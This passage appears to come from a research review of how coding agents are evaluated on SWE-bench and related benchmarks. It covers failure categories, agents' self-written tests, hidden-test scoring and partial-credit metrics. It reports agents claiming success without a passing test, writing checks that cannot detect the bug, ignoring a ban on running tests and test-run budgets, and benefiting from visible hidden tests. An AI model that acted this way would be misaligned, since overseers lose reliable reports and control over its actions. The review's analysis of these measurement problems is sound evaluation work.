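| PolyBench Verified | Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

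On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models usually failed after reaching the right code. Such cases made up 61% to 69% of their failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands, and 33% to 68% in LiveSWEAgent. On PolyBench Verified, the range across all three agents was only 6% to 34%, so the paper's main finding holds on SWE-bench Verified but not on PolyBench Verified. Kim and colleagues also write that in SWE-agent, failing to find the right files becomes the most common failure on PolyBench for every model except GPT-5, but their figures show this for only three of the seven models.

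"Right place" is also a generous label, because an agent needs to edit only half of the relevant functions to qualify. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the share for the five stronger models in SWE-agent to between 53% and 59%.

The researchers then compared the agents' edits with the reference patch in the 914 SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that fell into this category. They classified 39.7% of these runs as "coherence collapse", in which an agent reaches the right code and then abandons or overwrites its progress. This would be the same kind of loss that Gao and colleagues measured on short programs, but the evidence for it is weaker than the label suggests.

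In 266 of these 363 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times without coming close to the reference patch. The sorting rule counts the edits and compares their text with the reference, but it doesn't check whether any version worked, so these agents may never have had a working fix to lose. Some of the runs don't seem to belong in the category. The paper defines edit recall by the functions in the final patch, but in one of its examples that patch changes only an unrelated file, which would make edit recall zero. The researchers presumably counted edits from any point in the run.

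The other 97 runs contained edits that shared more than half of their wording with the reference patch. The match was close in 25 of them and exact in five. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the five exact matches, and all passed. In one of these runs, on Django issue 15277, Qwen3-32B correctly added a check for a missing length limit at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the change again with a larger block of surrounding code and deleted a neighboring line that the class needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

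Another of the 97 is less convincing. On an issue in matplotlib, a plotting library, GPT-5 got the first of two necessary changes exactly right but the second one wrong, so it apparently never had a complete fix to lose.

That leaves five confirmed losses among 1,607 classified failures. The true number is probably higher, since a working fix doesn't have to match the reference word for word and the researchers tested only the exact matches. They propose saving any edit that passes the tests, so that later edits can't destroy it. This would have rescued all five runs, but only if the agent could run the hidden tests. They also estimate that testing after every relevant edit could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs.

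There is better evidence for the broader point that finding the right code is often not enough. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. All the agents failed on the same 12 issues, even though the reference patch for each changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. One of these bugs occurs on high-resolution screens, where matplotlib doubles a figure's internal resolution. The faulty code saved the doubled value, so every save and reload doubled it again. The fix takes only three lines, but the agent has to understand how the saving code and the screen code interact.

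### Fixes that differ from the reference

A reference patch is only one way to fix a bug, so an agent that fixes it elsewhere in the code gets low recall. Kim and colleagues reply that successful agents mostly change the same code. On the 350 issues that at least two models solved, the models' patches always had at least one function in common, and on 93.7% of the issues they changed exactly the same functions.

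This is reasonable evidence for easy issues. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't cover issues that no model solved, where solutions may vary more. The models may also agree partly because the developers' fixes are public and could have been in their training data. In the early version, 106 of the successful runs (8.6%) had an edit recall below 0.8, and some of these fixed the bug in a completely different way, for example by editing a different file from the one in the reference patch.

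The failure categories apply only to failed runs, so a working alternative is never labeled a failure. They can still mislead when an agent pursues a valid alternative but gets one detail wrong. TRAJEVAL might classify that agent as never having found the right files, even though its solution needed only a small correction.

The results depend even more on which code counts as relevant. Kim and colleagues tried a wider definition that also includes functions that directly call a changed function or are called by one. This multiplied the number of relevant files by 11.7. Average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and 4,379 failed runs moved into the "missed the files" category. They keep the narrow definition because an agent certainly has to reach the code it must change, and because the wider one puts nearly all failures in a single category. The models ranked the same by recall under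 both definitions, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than the percentages.

*AgentLens* (2026) builds its reference from several successful runs instead of a single patch. It looks for "lucky passes", in which an agent succeeds despite a poor process. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that *AgentLens* found deficiencies such as blind retries, missing checks or disordered work in 10.7% of the passing runs it evaluated. Using several runs allows for different routes to a fix, but an agent that finds a new route could still look disordered.

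### Finding patterns with fixed rules

Shu and colleagues mostly don't use a reference patch. Their software, TraceProbe, sorts the actions in each agent's log into nine types, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command. It then labels the effect of each action, for example whether an edit remained at the end or the agent later reversed it. Finally, it applies rules with fixed thresholds to find named patterns.

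They ran five combinations of model and scaffold (the software around the model) on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, or 2,500 runs in total. The combinations were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5. The table shows how often six of the patterns occurred.

| Pattern | Rule | Successful runs | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% |
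| Re-read churn | At least three reads of one file within 10 actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Tool oscillation | At least two read–edit–read cycles on one file, with a failed or reversed edit each time | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Redundant search | The same search at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Unsupported completion claim | A final claim of success, with no passing test after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |
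| Structured plan absence | At least five edits, with no formal plan beforehand | 9.1% | 13.3% |

Search loops are the pattern most clearly linked to failure, but they are only weak evidence that a particular run will fail. Of the runs with a search loop, 66% succeeded, compared with 78% of those without one. Issue difficulty explains at least part of that gap, since search loops occurred in 34% of runs on the easiest issues and 68% on the hardest. Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, while tool oscillation, redundant searches and unsupported claims were more common in successful ones.

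The two successful runs on the issue pytest-7982 took 10 and 49 steps. This is a much wider gap than usual, as the median run took 27 steps in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 33 in OpenCode with GLM-5. The researchers marked the longer run's stretches of failure and recovery informally, as an illustration. Their published list has no rule defining that pattern, though tool oscillation is probably the closest.

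Comparing models within the same scaffold is fairer. In OpenCode, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 resolved almost the same share of issues, 71.6% and 71.4%. The median run took 33 steps with GLM-5 and 17 with Opus. The median share of failed actions was 8.3% with GLM-5 and 4.4% with Opus.

Agents with similar success rates very often work differently. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used 143,209 runs to compare 60 pairs of agents. The agents in each pair used the same scaffold but different models, and their success rates were within one percentage point of each other. They measured six aspects of each agent's work, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two aspects, and 58 differed on at least three. As a control, they split repeated runs of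 the same agent into two halves, which differed on three or more aspects in only 0.8% of the splits.

### Comparing failed and successful runs on the same issue

To reduce the effect of difficulty, Shu and colleagues also compared each failed run with a successful run on the same issue by a different model or scaffold, and looked for where the two diverged. When two models used OpenCode, the failed run worked in noticeably different functions from the successful one in only 17% to 20% of comparisons. The failing agent therefore usually reached much the same functions, which fits the results of Kim and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified. When one model used two scaffolds, the functions differed more often, in 43% of comparisons for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Opus 4.6.

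Differences in which files the agents choose are harder to interpret. With GPT-5.4, the failed run in one scaffold departed from the successful run in the other in 95.0% of comparisons, but comparing the two scaffolds without selecting for failures gave 93.0%. Codex and OpenCode evidently lead GPT-5.4 to explore different files whether or not it succeeds. With Opus 4.6, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, so departures are more closely linked to failure.

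TraceProbe measures agreement with one successful run, so the choice of that run could also affect the results. When the shortest successful run on each issue was used as the reference instead, the rating for file choice changed in only 0.69% of comparisons, but the rating for how steadily the agent edited changed in 22.1%. Successful agents apparently differ a good deal in how often they rewrite their own code.

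### Long runs and careful work

The 10-step run was probably the better of these two successful runs on the same issue, but shorter runs aren't better in general. In the data from Shu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode had the shortest runs of the five settings, with a median of 14 steps, and the lowest resolve rate, 64.2%. The same model in Codex took 24 steps and resolved 78.4%. Opus 4.6 also took more steps and resolved more issues in Claude Code than in OpenCode.

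Mehtiyev and Assunção show that differences in issue difficulty can create a misleading link between run length and failure. Across different issues, an agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, because hard issues cause both long runs and failures. But when different agents are compared on the same issue, the failed runs tend to be shorter. The agents that succeeded more often gathered more information before editing and put more effort into checking their work.

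Runs of similar length can also differ greatly in quality. On one Django issue, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, both in SWE-agent. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and solved the issue. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

A model can also take more steps because its user asked for more thorough work. Badertdinov and Golubev compared runs of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at different reasoning-effort settings. The average number of actions rose from 31.3 at the lowest setting to 54.4 at the highest, and about 13 of the 23 extra actions were searches and reads. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The number of actions after the last edit or passing test fell slightly, so the agent wasn't just continuing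 to work after it had finished. Extra checking doesn't guarantee a better patch, but a score that penalized every additional step would count it as waste.

Failed actions are better evidence of waste than length is, and the 49-step run looks poor mainly because of its repeated failures. But a script that reproduces a bug is supposed to fail at first, and if the log records only the error, a reader may not be able to tell that failure from a mistyped command.

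### Whether changing the path would help

A measure that predicts success well may not show a developer what to change. The early version of *Coherence Collapse* reported that precision and recall at the three stages could predict a model's pass@1 with an average error of 1.20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on 60% of the issues and predicted the share of successes on the rest. With OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent on SWE-bench Verified, the average errors were about two points. These predictions depended mostly on recall and little on precision, which is another reason not to equate broad exploration with failure.

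The small errors are less impressive than they seem. The researchers apparently trained a separate classifier for each model, so the training data already reflected how often that model succeeds. With a random split, assuming the same success rate on the remaining issues would give an average error of about three points. Mistakes about individual runs can also cancel out in the total. The classifiers also need the reference patch, so they can't predict success on a new issue. The current version of the paper no longer includes this result.

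In a more informative experiment, the researchers intervened during the run. When an agent opened a file that the reference patch changes, they told it that the file was relevant. In SWE-agent, this raised GPT-5's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.6 percentage points from 66.0%. The early version also reported a gain of 2.2 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B, and an early abstract reported cost savings of 20% to 31%. The current version keeps the GPT-5 result but omits the smaller gain and the savings, so those figures shouldn't count as current findings.

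The gain is good evidence that GPT-5 does better when it knows it is in the right file. But the confirmation came from the answer key, which no agent has in practice. The confirmation also gave the agent new information, so the experiment can't show that an agent would do better just by opening fewer files.

Kim and colleagues therefore tried a substitute, treating a file as relevant if at least three of the six other models had opened it while working on the same issue. Only about half of these files were in the reference patch, but on almost every issue at least one was. With this feedback, GPT-5 solved 39 issues it had previously failed and failed 24 it had solved, a net gain of 15 issues or 3.0 points. This gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The method also depends on runs by six other models, and a comparison at a matched budget would have to count those runs.

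*CodeGrep* (2026) describes a case of guidance that doesn't come from the reference patch. On Django issue 15278, an agent spent its early steps searching for "oauth2", the name of an outside package in the bug report, and failed after 74 actions. When CodeGrep, a trained search tool, directed the same agent to the right file, the agent resolved the issue in 15 actions, though one case can't show how often this works.

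There is less evidence of this kind for the patterns in TraceProbe. Shu and colleagues say the patterns are clues for someone inspecting a run and don't establish why it failed, and they leave experiments with changed prompts or tools to future work. Those experiments could start with search loops. Researchers could save a run after its tenth search in a row and continue it from that point several times, with and without an instruction to start editing. Huang and colleagues already branch saved runs in this way to study outdated information. If the runs given the instruction succeeded less often, the long search was probably useful.

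## Whether tests run along the way show real progress

Unlike search patterns and reversed edits, test results could show whether the code is getting better, and agents that fix repository issues run tests often. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found an average of 8.8 test runs per issue in 7,745 public logs from SWE-bench. For every combination of agent and model, tests passed more often late in the agent's run than early. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share of test runs that passed rose from 42% in the first third of the agent's run to 72% in the last third.

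A rising pass rate over a run looks like steady progress, but the agent usually chooses the tests and often writes them. Some early failures may be deliberate, from scripts written to reproduce the bug, and some late passes may come from tests unrelated to it.

### What a passing check can show

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix how a date formatter handles locales. The agent edits the formatter and writes a test that checks whether the output is a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the edit too.

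To find out how common this is, Xu and Wu saved the repository's state each time an agent ran a check after its first edit to the program. They separated the agent's test files from its other changes, then ran the same check on the original faulty code, the agent's code at that point, and the developers' fix. The table shows the results for 2,548 checks that passed during the run and that they could compare across all three versions.

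| Faulty code | Agent's code | Developers' fix | What the pass shows | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The agent's code and the developers' fix both correct something the check covers | 1,007 |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The agent changed something, but the developers' fix doesn't do the same | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The agent hasn't broken what the check covers | 1,141 |
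| Passes | Passes | Fails | The check accepts the faulty code and rejects the developers' fix | 30 |

They count a passing check as evidence about the bug if the same check fails on the faulty code. Of the passing checks, 54.0% met this definition. The other 46.0% couldn't show that the bug was gone, though some were still useful because an agent needs to know whether it has broken anything.

The checks came from 643 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 issues, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of more recent issues. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent received messages meant to improve its checks, so the share of checks that miss the bug may be higher in ordinary runs.

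The definition is also broad, because it includes the 370 checks that the developers' fix fails. Only 39.5% of the passing checks failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. However, Xu and Wu left out a separate 370 passing checks that they couldn't compare, for example because a test imported a function the agent had just added. If all of these tested the bug, the share that didn't would fall from 46% to 40%.

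Of the runs without messages, 72.9% had at least one check that tested the bug by the broader definition, and in 23.8% the agent submitted a patch after passing some checks, none of which tested the bug. On a subset of 20 issues, a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did this in 40.5% of runs, while Sol did it in 18.9%.

### Better checks with the same resolve rate

Runs with better evidence were more likely to succeed. Xu and Wu tried to predict which runs would resolve their issue. When they used only basic facts about the task, the chance of ranking a successful run above a failed one was 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. Adding information about the checks raised it to 0.69.

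However, giving agents better evidence did not measurably improve the results. After a passing check, some agents received a general reminder that the check might not cover the reported problem, while others learned whether it also passed on the faulty code.

| Message after a passing check | Submitted with no check that tested the bug | Resolve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.8% | 65.9% |
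| General reminder | 21.4% | 66.0% |
| Result on the faulty code | 13.6% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, the result on the faulty code reduced poorly supported submissions by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The estimated change in the resolve rate was 0.5 points (interval −3.7 to 4.7). Perhaps bugs that are easy to test are also easy to fix, which would explain the link between evidence and success. The extra checks may also have confirmed patches that were already right, or revealed faults that the agent couldn't repair. A developer reviewing the patch would still have better evidence.

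### Repairing code without running it

Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether running code is worth its cost. They gave three agents the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from SWE-bench. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. Each agent attempted every issue under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs:

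- no execution, with a prompt that forbade project tests and scripts, and without the software the project needs to run
- a budget of one test run
- a budget of three test runs
- no limit, but a prompt to consider the cost of each run
- no limit and no such prompt

The table compares no execution with unlimited execution, with the figure for no execution first. Tokens and time are averages per issue.

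| Agent | Issues | Resolved (%) | Tokens (thousands) | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 → 64 | 69 → 158 | 531 → 1,028 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 → 67 | 63 → 167 | 573 → 1,234 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 → 73 | 409 → 473 | 570 → 618 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 → 75 | 539 → 544 | 724 → 723 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 → 6 | 196 → 266 | 585 → 1,033 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 → 14 | 109 → 337 | 402 → 1,232 |

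For Claude Code and Codex, unlimited execution raised the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 points. It more than doubled Claude Code's token use and roughly doubled its time, but increased Codex's token use and time much less. Working without execution also avoids having to build a working environment for every repository.

None of the differences in resolve rate was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that execution made no difference. Lin and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than five points in only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified. Because Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban, they repeated its Verified runs with the test commands blocked. It then resolved 63 issues, compared with 67 when it could run anything. A benefit of a few points is quite possible, and for many users a few more resolved issues would be worth twice the tokens.

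The two budget conditions show little about the effect of real limits, because the agents mostly ignored the budgets. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code attempted more than six per issue and OpenCode more than eleven. OpenCode got its best results in this condition, resolving 14% and 17% of issues. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlimited execution filled OpenCode's limited context with test output. That seems doubtful, since on Lite OpenCode completed more test runs with the budget than without it.

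OpenCode was also meant to guard against memorized fixes, since its model's training ended before Verified appeared, but the fixes were already public in the older SWE-bench, from which Verified was selected. OpenCode also resolved so few issues without execution that its score had little room to fall.

### Why the agents' own tests helped so little

Claude Code and Codex rarely needed to run code to find the right place to edit. On issues they resolved both with and without running code, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. They made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their runs.

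Their tests also gave little warning of failure. Among the issues that Claude Code failed in both conditions, it had tested its edited code on 80, and on 65 of those (81%) at least one test run had passed. For Codex, the figure was 52 out of 52. One pass at any point is a low bar, but the overall pass rates are not much more informative:

| Share of test runs after the first edit that passed | Issues resolved in both conditions | Issues failed in both conditions |
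| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 48.6% | 40.7% |
| Codex | 51.7% | 55.6% |

Codex's tests passed slightly more often on the issues it failed to solve than on the issues it solved. Their results were therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would succeed.

In Arimbur's experiment on short programs, by contrast, repairs raised scores by up to 30 points. The error messages in that experiment came from the same tests that decided the score. The value of running code depends heavily on which tests are available, so Lin and colleagues' results don't show that running code is useless in general. They note that speeding up a program, for instance, may require measurements.

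### A rising pass rate on the wrong tests

In an invented example, a function splits a restaurant bill, but when three people share $10.00, it charges each of them $3.33, leaving the total a cent short. The agent decides that the function should also handle bad input, and writes four tests. They check that the function returns one share per person, rejects a bill for zero people, rejects a negative total and accepts a total entered as text. Three of the four hidden tests check bills that divide evenly, and the fourth checks that the shares of the $10.00 bill add up to $10.00.

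| Version | Agent's own tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Issue resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Revision 0 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Revision 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Revision 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | No |

The agent's pass rate rises from 25% to 100%, and each revision adds something. But none of them fixes the missing cent, so the hidden test result never changes.

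During a run, the agent may add or delete tests. Its pass rate can then rise because the tests got easier, even if the program stayed the same. Running the final set of tests on every saved version would remove this problem, but those tests might still miss bugs.

Visible and hidden results can diverge even when the agent doesn't write the tests. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database. Agents could use the provided cases but were scored on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare the two, final submissions scored 18 points higher on the provided cases. Some tasks deliberately used a different kind of hidden case, but the gap was still 10.6 points where both sets were the same kind. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 (15%) passed every provided check and scored zero on the hidden cases.

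The researchers also gave agents another hour to improve finished work on two of the tasks. In nearly nine out of ten instances where the work got worse, the score on the provided cases stayed the same or rose.

The provided cases were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the one of eight attempts that scored highest on them raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from picking by the hidden score itself. So visible tests can help an agent decide which version to keep, even if they greatly overstate how good it is. They may be less reliable on complicated programs. *SpecBench* (2026), which uses visible tests of single features and hidden tests of combined features, reports a larger gap between visible and hidden scores on more complex tasks.

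### Saving every version and scoring it later

An evaluator can avoid relying on visible tests by saving each version of the code and running the hidden tests on each one after the run. This doesn't affect how the agent works, so its final score doesn't change.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, did this on a large scale to study whether a model's internal state reflects the quality of its code. They saved the program after every action that changed it, in 22,714 runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. This gave them 79,480 versions to test, or 3.5 per run, well below the 10- to 40-fold increase in test runs that Kim and colleagues feared. But saving after every edit also captures half-finished changes.

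*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) saved a version of the code whenever the agent ran its own tests, on the theory that the agent then had something worth checking. It used the timing of those tests and ignored their results. This produced an average of 2.35 versions per run in addition to the final one. Testing them took ordinary processor time but no further work by the model. *CodeLift* then used the hidden results to train the model, giving credit for steps that improved the code even if later edits spoiled it.

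The computing time needed depends mostly on how long the hidden tests take. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allows ten minutes for them, and *Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build whole repositories, allows two hours. At 3.5 versions per run, testing could take up to 35 minutes per run under the first limit and seven hours under the second. One OWE-Bench task needs about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics chip just to score one submission on the provided cases. Scoring the 112 final submissions alone would have taken 168 hours, so Cole and colleagues skipped it.

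An evaluator with less money could score every version in a random sample of runs. A binary search for the first working version would also cost less, but it could miss a fix that the agent made and later lost.

The hidden tests must also stay out of the agent's workspace. In an early setup for *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, hidden tests from earlier requests remained in the repository, where agents could see them while working on later requests. The researchers then switched to saving the code before adding any hidden tests and scoring a disposable copy. Leaving the tests visible had raised results by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean runs in both setups. However, a program that worked for the agent may fail in a clean copy. The copy in *Zero2Repo*, for example, leaves out packages that the agent installed outside its workspace.

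When it works, this method can show how much of the progress was real and when it happened. On the two OWE-Bench tasks with the extra hour, the hidden score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last quarter. Across the benchmark, the version the agent chose as its final submission scored less than 2 points below the best version it had submitted during the run. The agents evidently lost little by choosing the wrong version, even though they greatly overestimated their scores.

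### When the agent sees the hidden results

Hidden tests can be used before a run ends, as long as the agent doesn't learn the results. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents extend a feature in stages, runs hidden tests after each stage but doesn't tell the agent about failures or undo its work.

The task changes when agents use test feedback to revise their code, as they do with the judge's feedback in EvoCodeBench. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) also lets agents submit programs to private tests during the run, but limits them to three submissions.

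Feedback that reports only pass or fail can still raise an agent's score a lot. Suppose each program an agent writes has an independent 50% chance of being correct, and the agent can't tell which ones are. It succeeds half the time if it must submit one program without feedback, but 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) if it can submit up to three and stop at the first pass, even though its code is no better. If the feedback also includes failing inputs, the agent can start fitting its program to those particular tests.

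The same caution applies to saved versions. If an evaluator picks the best one by its results on the hidden tests, the agent's score becomes an ever-passed rate, meaning the share of tasks for which at least one saved version passed.

Feedback from a judge is fair if the agent will have one in practice, as in a programming contest. To check whether the program also works beyond the judge's tests, the evaluator then needs a separate set of tests whose results the agent never sees. Training on hidden results requires a similar separation, and *CodeLift* trained on one collection of issues and evaluated on others.

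Xu and Wu's replay on the original, faulty code gives the agent better feedback without using hidden tests. It needs only that code, which the agent already has, and took a median of 11 seconds per run. But it can't catch every irrelevant test. In the restaurant example, the three tests for bad input fail on the original code and pass on the last revision, so the agent would learn that they distinguish the two versions, but not that they are unrelated to the missing cent.

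## Partial progress, regressions and the cost of failed repairs

Scoring every saved version with hidden tests shows little if versions are graded only as pass or fail and none of them passes. On a task that has hundreds of tests and requires changes in twenty files, nearly every version fails, including one that needs only one more line. Several research groups have therefore tried to grade failing attempts by counting the failing tests a patch makes pass, the tests it breaks, or the stages an agent completed before it went wrong.

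### Bugs that need several edits

Many bugs need edits in several separate places, called hunks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on 404 of these multi-hunk bugs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from Python issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Flash. These are 2025 models, so the agents' success rates are out of date. On the Java bugs, the agents could run the tests used to judge their repairs.

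Nashid and colleagues scored each patch in three main ways:

- Localization success is 1 if the patch changes every file that the developers' fix changes, and 0 otherwise. It is stricter than the recall scores of Kim and colleagues, which give credit for finding some of the files.
- Repair accuracy is 1 if no test fails after the patch, and 0 otherwise.
- Regression reduction is the number of failing tests before the patch minus the number after it. It has no value if the patched code doesn't compile.

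| Agent | Changed all the right files | Repaired | Average regression reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 66.09% | 92.82% | +2.17 |
| Codex | 75.25% | 87.38% | +2.16 |
| Gemini CLI | 49.26% | 43.07% | −2.10 |
| Qwen Code | 40.35% | 26.98% | −1.50 |

Claude Code repaired 375 bugs but changed every file that the developers had changed on only 267, so at least 108 of its repairs left at least one of those files unchanged. In one case, the developers dealt with a possible crash by reorganizing three files, while Claude Code added a check to one of them and passed every test. But on seven of the 12 bugs that no agent fixed, at least one agent had changed all the files the developers had changed.

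The hardest of the 12 needed 26 edits in 16 files. Claude Code changed three of those files, and Codex changed two of them along with two unrelated files. Gemini CLI made 51 edits to a single file, and Qwen Code produced no valid patch after 86 tool calls. All four get zero for repair, though Claude Code had started on the right change.

### A few disastrous patches

On average, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code left more failing tests than they started with. Nashid and colleagues describe this as one or two new failures per repair attempt, but a typical patch did not increase the number of failing tests. Of Qwen Code's patches, 58.1% left that number unchanged, 31.6% lowered it and 10.4% raised it, in the worst case by 543.

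That patch accounts for almost all of Qwen Code's negative average. An average of −1.50 over the 392 patches that compiled is a total of −588, so the other 391 patches together added about 45 failures, or roughly 0.1 each. Gemini CLI's worst patch added 488 failures, about 60% of that agent's total. These patches matter to anyone who merges code without running the tests, but the number of failures is a poor measure of the damage, because one misspelt import can make 500 tests fail and a developer can correct it in a minute.

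The subtraction also hides regressions when a patch repairs more tests than it breaks. A bug in the Closure compiler needed coordinated changes to three files. Claude Code changed two of them and fixed all 12 failing tests, but it broke two others because the third file was still written for the old data format. That gives a regression reduction of +10. Codex fixed 10 of the 12 and caused two new failures, which gives +8. Both scores look good even though the patches leave the program inconsistent.

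When Nashid and colleagues gave Gemini CLI better tools for searching the code, it repaired 47 of 82 bugs instead of 39, but its average regression reduction fell from −0.96 to −1.78. They suggest that the tools encouraged more ambitious edits, which is possible, but a single patch that broke about 60 tests would lower the average as much.

Partial improvement was rare in this study. Qwen Code lowered the number of failing tests on 125 bugs and fully repaired 109, so it made only partial progress on about 16. One reason is that most of the bugs probably had only a few failing tests, judging by Claude Code's average reduction of 2.17.

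Another reason is that a partial fix often doesn't make any test pass. *HarnessX* (2026) classed 62% of failures on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Verified as incomplete fixes, in which the agent found the right region but changed only one of the places that needed it. In one of the Python bugs from Nashid and colleagues, text could arrive in two formats, and the fix needed six edits in two files. Three agents converted the text where it entered a function but didn't change the later comparisons. The original test still failed and other tests broke, so their patches scored worse than no patch, even though the first step was sensible.

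### Fix Rate and step score

Larger tasks leave more room between nothing and success. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-EVO*, collected 48 tasks from the release notes of seven Python projects. The agent has to turn one version of a project into the next. The developers changed 21 files per task on average, and a task has 874 tests, of which about 81 fail at the start and should pass at the end. For each task, the Fix Rate is:

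Fix Rate = (failing tests that the patch fixes) / (failing tests that it should fix), if every test that should keep passing still does

Fix Rate = 0, if the patch breaks any of those tests

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A task's Fix Rate is 1 only if it also counts as resolved.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, use a gentler measure on 20 tasks that would each take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. They divide a task into steps and check each one, for example by testing whether a server responds on the right port. The step score is a simple percentage:

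step score = 100 × (steps completed) / (all steps)

Each run gets one score for the new requirements and another for existing behavior that should still work. It passes only if both scores are 100.

Suppose a project has 100 tests, 10 of which fail. One patch fixes six of the failing tests but breaks two that had passed. Another fixes four and breaks none. For simplicity, each test counts as one step.

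| Measure | Fixes 6, breaks 2 | Fixes 4, breaks 0 | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | No | No | No |
| Regression reduction | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Fix Rate | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Step score, new requirements | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Step score, existing behavior | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all tests passed | 94% | 94% | 90% |

The first patch leaves four of the original failures and adds two new ones, so its regression reduction is 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the cautious patch's. The Fix Rate distinguishes the two patches but gives the first the same score as doing nothing. The two step scores report gains and losses separately, but a reader could easily miss from a score of 97.8% that the patch broke something.

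The simplest remedy is to publish the two counts, six fixed and two broken, along with the number of tests in each group. Readers can then calculate any of these measures and decide how much a regression matters. They can't do this with EvoCodeBench's average passed cases metric, which appears to leave out failing programs.

### What the partial scores added

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the top score on LongCLI-Bench in February 2026. Feng and colleagues ran each task three times. The agent passed 10 of its 60 runs (16.7%), but its average step score for new requirements was 50.7%. In another two runs, it met every new requirement but broke something that had worked.

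Its step score for existing behavior was 99.1%, yet 13 of the 60 runs (21.7%) caused at least one regression. The average stayed high because each of these runs broke only a few of many checks. OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest share of runs without regressions, 88.3%, and the lowest step score for new requirements, 25.3%. An agent that changes nothing causes no regressions, and Feng and colleagues suggest that OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.1 broke less because it changed less.

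They also write that most tasks stall below 30% completion, but this is true for only four of the nine systems they tested. With Opus 4.6, 38.3% of runs stalled below that level. A low step score also doesn't show that the agent failed early, because the score counts completed steps without identifying them.

Some evidence from the same benchmark suggests that partial scores reflect how close an agent is to finishing. Feng and colleagues let agents try again with feedback from the scoring tests. After three rounds, Opus 4.6 passed 55.0% of the tasks, up from 16.7%, but its step score rose only from 50.7% to 63.6%. If 55% of the tasks were complete, the rest had an average step score of at most 19%, compared with about 38% for the incomplete tasks in the original runs. The agent apparently finished many of the half-done tasks and made little progress on those it had barely started. However,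 an agent without feedback from the scoring tests might not have finished the half-done tasks.

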